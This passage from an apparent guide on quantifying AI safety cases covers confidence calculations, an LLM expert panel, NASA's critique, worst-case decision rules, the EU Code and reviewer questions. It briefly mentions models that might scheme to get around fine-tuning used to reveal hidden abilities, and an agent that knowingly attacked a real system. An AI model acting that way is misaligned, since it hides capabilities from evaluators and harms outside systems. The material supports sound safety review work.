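The total is only useful if the argument behind it is sound, so a board may also want to know how much confidence the argument deserves. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate this confidence for part of their case about cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases.

The fragment's main claim is that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims support this: monitoring detects every new type within one day, staff update the safety case within five more, and the developer takes the model offline within another day. The other four parts are assumptions. One is that the stages follow each other without delay, and each sub-claim has one of its own, such as that a rehearsed shutdown resembles a real one.

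They passed confidence up to the main claim in two ways. The product method multiplies the confidence in each part. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence:

confidence in the claim ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts about its parts).

For illustration, they gave the evidence for the three sub-claims confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%. Multiplying these gives 43%, and doubts about the assumptions lowered the result to about 20%. Together, all the doubts added up to more than 1, so the sum-of-doubts method gave a confidence of zero.

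They then asked how much confidence each of the seven parts would need for the fragment to reach 95%. If every part has the same confidence p, the product method requires p⁷ = 0.95 and the sum-of-doubts method requires 1 − 7 × (1 − p) = 0.95. Both give about 99.3%. That figure would be hard to defend for the claim that executives would shut down a profitable model within a day. A complete safety case is also much larger than this fragment. With 70 parts at 99.3% each, the product is about 61%.

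Barrett and colleagues point out that, under both methods, an author who writes down a hidden assumption improves the case but lowers the calculated confidence. Like the sum over paths, the sum-of-doubts bound holds under any dependence between claims, although they state that it assumes independence. The bound can still understate confidence, because one underlying problem may cause several of the doubts.

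### Language models as a panel of experts

The calculation needs a probability for each part, and Barrett and colleagues tested whether language models could supply them. They adapted the Delphi method, replacing the human experts with models. Their 50 "experts" were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 percentage points. Experts whose answers had changed little between rounds received more weight in the final figure.

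To test the panel, the researchers gave it 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All were posted after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended that October. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters, and the researchers report that it was better calibrated on these questions. They think the comparison put the panel at a disadvantage, because the human forecasters could draw on months of later news. The panel's members also tended to disagree more on questions the panel got wrong, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

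Good calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If 40% of the questions resolve as "yes", a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which questions are more likely to resolve as "yes".

The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight doubts about the cyber case was justified. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including 69% for "serious attacks may stay undisclosed". It gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning, the further training that testers use to bring out hidden abilities. Over ten repetitions, the estimates varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

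This consistency, which the researchers present as a strength, makes the procedure easy to repeat. But 50 copies of one model share the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people with different experience. Nobody has checked the eight estimates against outcomes. The researchers also suggest combining models with human experts, which seems a better use of the method. A developer could use the panel to decide which doubts to investigate first, but shouldn't enter its figures into the safety case as measurements.

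### NASA's review and the replies to it

Graydon and Holloway (2016; journal version 2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 12 methods of this general kind for NASA. They tried to reproduce each method's worked example, then changed the inputs to see whether the result remained plausible. They found implausible results for nine of the 12. Of the other three, two had no worked example and one had an unsuitable example.

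One method calculated a score for how well the evidence supported a claim that a system's hazards were under control. With good evidence for all 21 hazards, the score was 0.80. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence for one hazard with very poor evidence, the score fell only to 0.77, because the good evidence for the other 20 masked the problem. When they then relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, the score fell to 0.08, even though neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

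In another method, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Reducing confidence in the list from 85% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only from 89% to 86%. The method can therefore produce high confidence in safety even when the assessor has almost no confidence in the list.

Graydon and Holloway also criticised proposals that produce a number with no guidance on how to use it. A board that hears "80% confidence" does not know whether that is enough to approve the system. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on these methods for such decisions without strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy. Many practitioners seem to share their doubts. In a study of 19 practitioners that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

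Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, answer the counterexamples one by one. In Assurance 2.0, which they developed, reviewers must first agree that every claim is adequately supported and the logic is sound. A hazard with very poor evidence would fail at that stage, so nobody would calculate a score that could hide it. They also multiply by their confidence that the list of hazards is complete, instead of averaging it in. If confidence in the other claims is 90%, then 85% confidence in the list gives 76.5% overall, and 0.1% confidence in the list would give about 0.1%.

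They accept part of the criticism and no longer recommend the product and sum-of-doubts methods for general use, because these always give very low results for a large case and the results hardly depend on how the argument works. Their new method takes account of why an author combined several claims. If two different checks look for the same fault, the second should raise confidence. If each claim covers a separate part of the system, a weighted average may be appropriate. The product is still right in some special cases.

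This is a good reply to the counterexamples, but it also makes the number less important, because reviewers have done most of the assessment before anyone calculates it. Graydon and Holloway had asked for experiments or historical studies, and a better formula does not replace them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the figures mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more effort would help. In his 2024 slides for NCC Group, a security company, Bloomfield likewise writes that the purpose of such calculations is to explore trade-offs, "not deliver verdict". The evaluator gives the verdict in a written statement.

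### Deciding when the answer is a range

A board can compare a range with a risk threshold, the highest risk it has agreed to accept. If the whole range is below the threshold, the risk is acceptable, provided the range covers every path. If the whole range is above it, the board should refuse. If the threshold falls inside the range, the evidence is not enough to decide. In the running example, before the developer added the automatic stop, the threshold of 1 in 10,000 fell between the estimate of 3.5 in 100,000 and the bound of 1.3 in 1,000.

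The board should also check the threshold against the number of runs. If the probability of harm is exactly 1 in 10,000 per run, a developer should expect one harmful run, on average, over 10,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63%. A board that wants to avoid any harmful run needs a much lower threshold.

Sometimes the board has to choose between options before anyone can narrow the range. It can then use the cautious rule from Sahlin and Weirich's reply to Elga, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected value across that range is highest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule a formal basis in 1989.

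In the next example, a test with the live registry is worth $2,000 to the developer, a test with a local copy is worth $1,500 because it is less realistic, and an attack on an outside system costs $2 million.

| Option | Range for the chance of an attack | Highest expected value | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live registry | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $1,980 | $0 |
| Local copy | 0 to 1 in 100,000 | $1,500 | $1,480 |

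The rule favours the local copy because $1,480 is more than $0. Someone who was sure that the true chance with the live registry was 1 in 100,000 would choose the live registry instead.

Vanessa Kosoy uses the same idea in infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of agents that learn about a world too complex for them to model exactly. These agents use sets of probability distributions and choose the course of action with the best worst-case expected value. The theory describes how an ideal agent should learn and act, so it does not specify where a safety board's range should end.

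Critics object that the rule is too cautious because it uses only the worst probability. If the live registry's true risk is 1 in 100,000, choosing the local copy costs the developer almost $5 million over 10,000 runs. The choice also depends heavily on the upper end of the range. If the author had put it at 2.5 in 10,000, the lowest value for the live registry would have been $1,500, and the developer would have chosen it under the rule. The rule can therefore lead a developer to choose a well-studied option over a poorly studied one that is actually safer.

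The rule still makes sense for harms that a developer cannot undo, especially when outsiders would suffer them. It also gives the developer a reason to collect evidence that narrows the range. But the board has to count the harms of the cautious option too. If tests with a local copy fail to reveal a dangerous ability, the developer may later release a model that does more damage than the tests could have done.

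### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models, whose risks could affect society on a large scale. Developers who sign up must describe and justify their criteria for acceptable risk, including risk tiers and the safeguards each would require.

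Measure 3.4 requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each such risk, but the estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. According to Touzet and colleagues, a semi-quantitative estimate attaches numbers to ratings that would otherwise be verbal. Their example is the UK's National Risk Register, which compares threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. A safety case with mixed treatments could therefore meet the Code's format requirement. A developer may argue for one path without giving a number, but must still give some estimate of the risk that path belongs to.

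According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety policies, developers then decide whether to proceed based on whether they consider the risks acceptable. They choose the criteria themselves. Touzet and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement, in which independent experts audit the developer's risk model and a regulator compares the results with limits set in advance. This would make it harder for a developer to adjust the limits after seeing the results.

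*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* found that developers use terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them, and that it is unclear who has the final say on pausing development. Several developers also measure their risk relative to competitors, so a general decline in standards could make each developer's risk look acceptable. A board that has not defined "acceptable" cannot determine that a safety case fails, whatever form its estimates take.

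### Questions for the reviewer

Each question in the next table is meant to expose a particular fault. The examples refer to the four paths above, after the developer has added the automatic stop.

| Question | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| What does the total leave out? | The author has counted the registry path as zero because it has no figure |
| Has harm occurred elsewhere by a path that is not in the table? | The table omits an agent that knows a system is real and attacks it anyway, as Claude Opus 4.7 did |
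| Does each bound allow for errors in its inputs? | Using the upper limit of 0.018 for A raises the bound from 1.7 to 3 in 100,000 and uses up more than half of the remaining margin |
| Do several paths rely on the same safeguard? | The ownership check protects the target list, and the argument about decoys depends on that list too |
| Did someone set the threshold before seeing the result? | The developer has chosen a limit that the tests were already known to meet |
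| What result would have led the author to recommend refusal? | The author would have recommended approval whatever the evidence showed |

The reviewer should also ask which events would make the answers out of date. The EU Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and lighter tests at points that the developer defines in advance, for example by training compute or user access. A safety case can be more specific by linking each event to the work it requires:

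- **A new version of the agent:** repeat the decoy trial, and check whether the automatic stop still works against the new version.
- **New staff, a heavier workload or a changed procedure:** measure the open routes, the pre-run check and the ownership check again.
- **An incident at another developer:** look for the same path in this case, and add it before recalculating the total.
- **A harmful run or a near miss:** revise the figure for that path, and ask whether the same mistake affects other parts of the argument.
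- **More runs than planned:** recalculate the expected harm. At 8 in 100,000 per run, 10,000 runs mean 0.8 expected harmful runs, and 100,000 runs mean eight.

Until the author has finished this work, the board should withdraw its approval for any test that depends on the outdated evidence.
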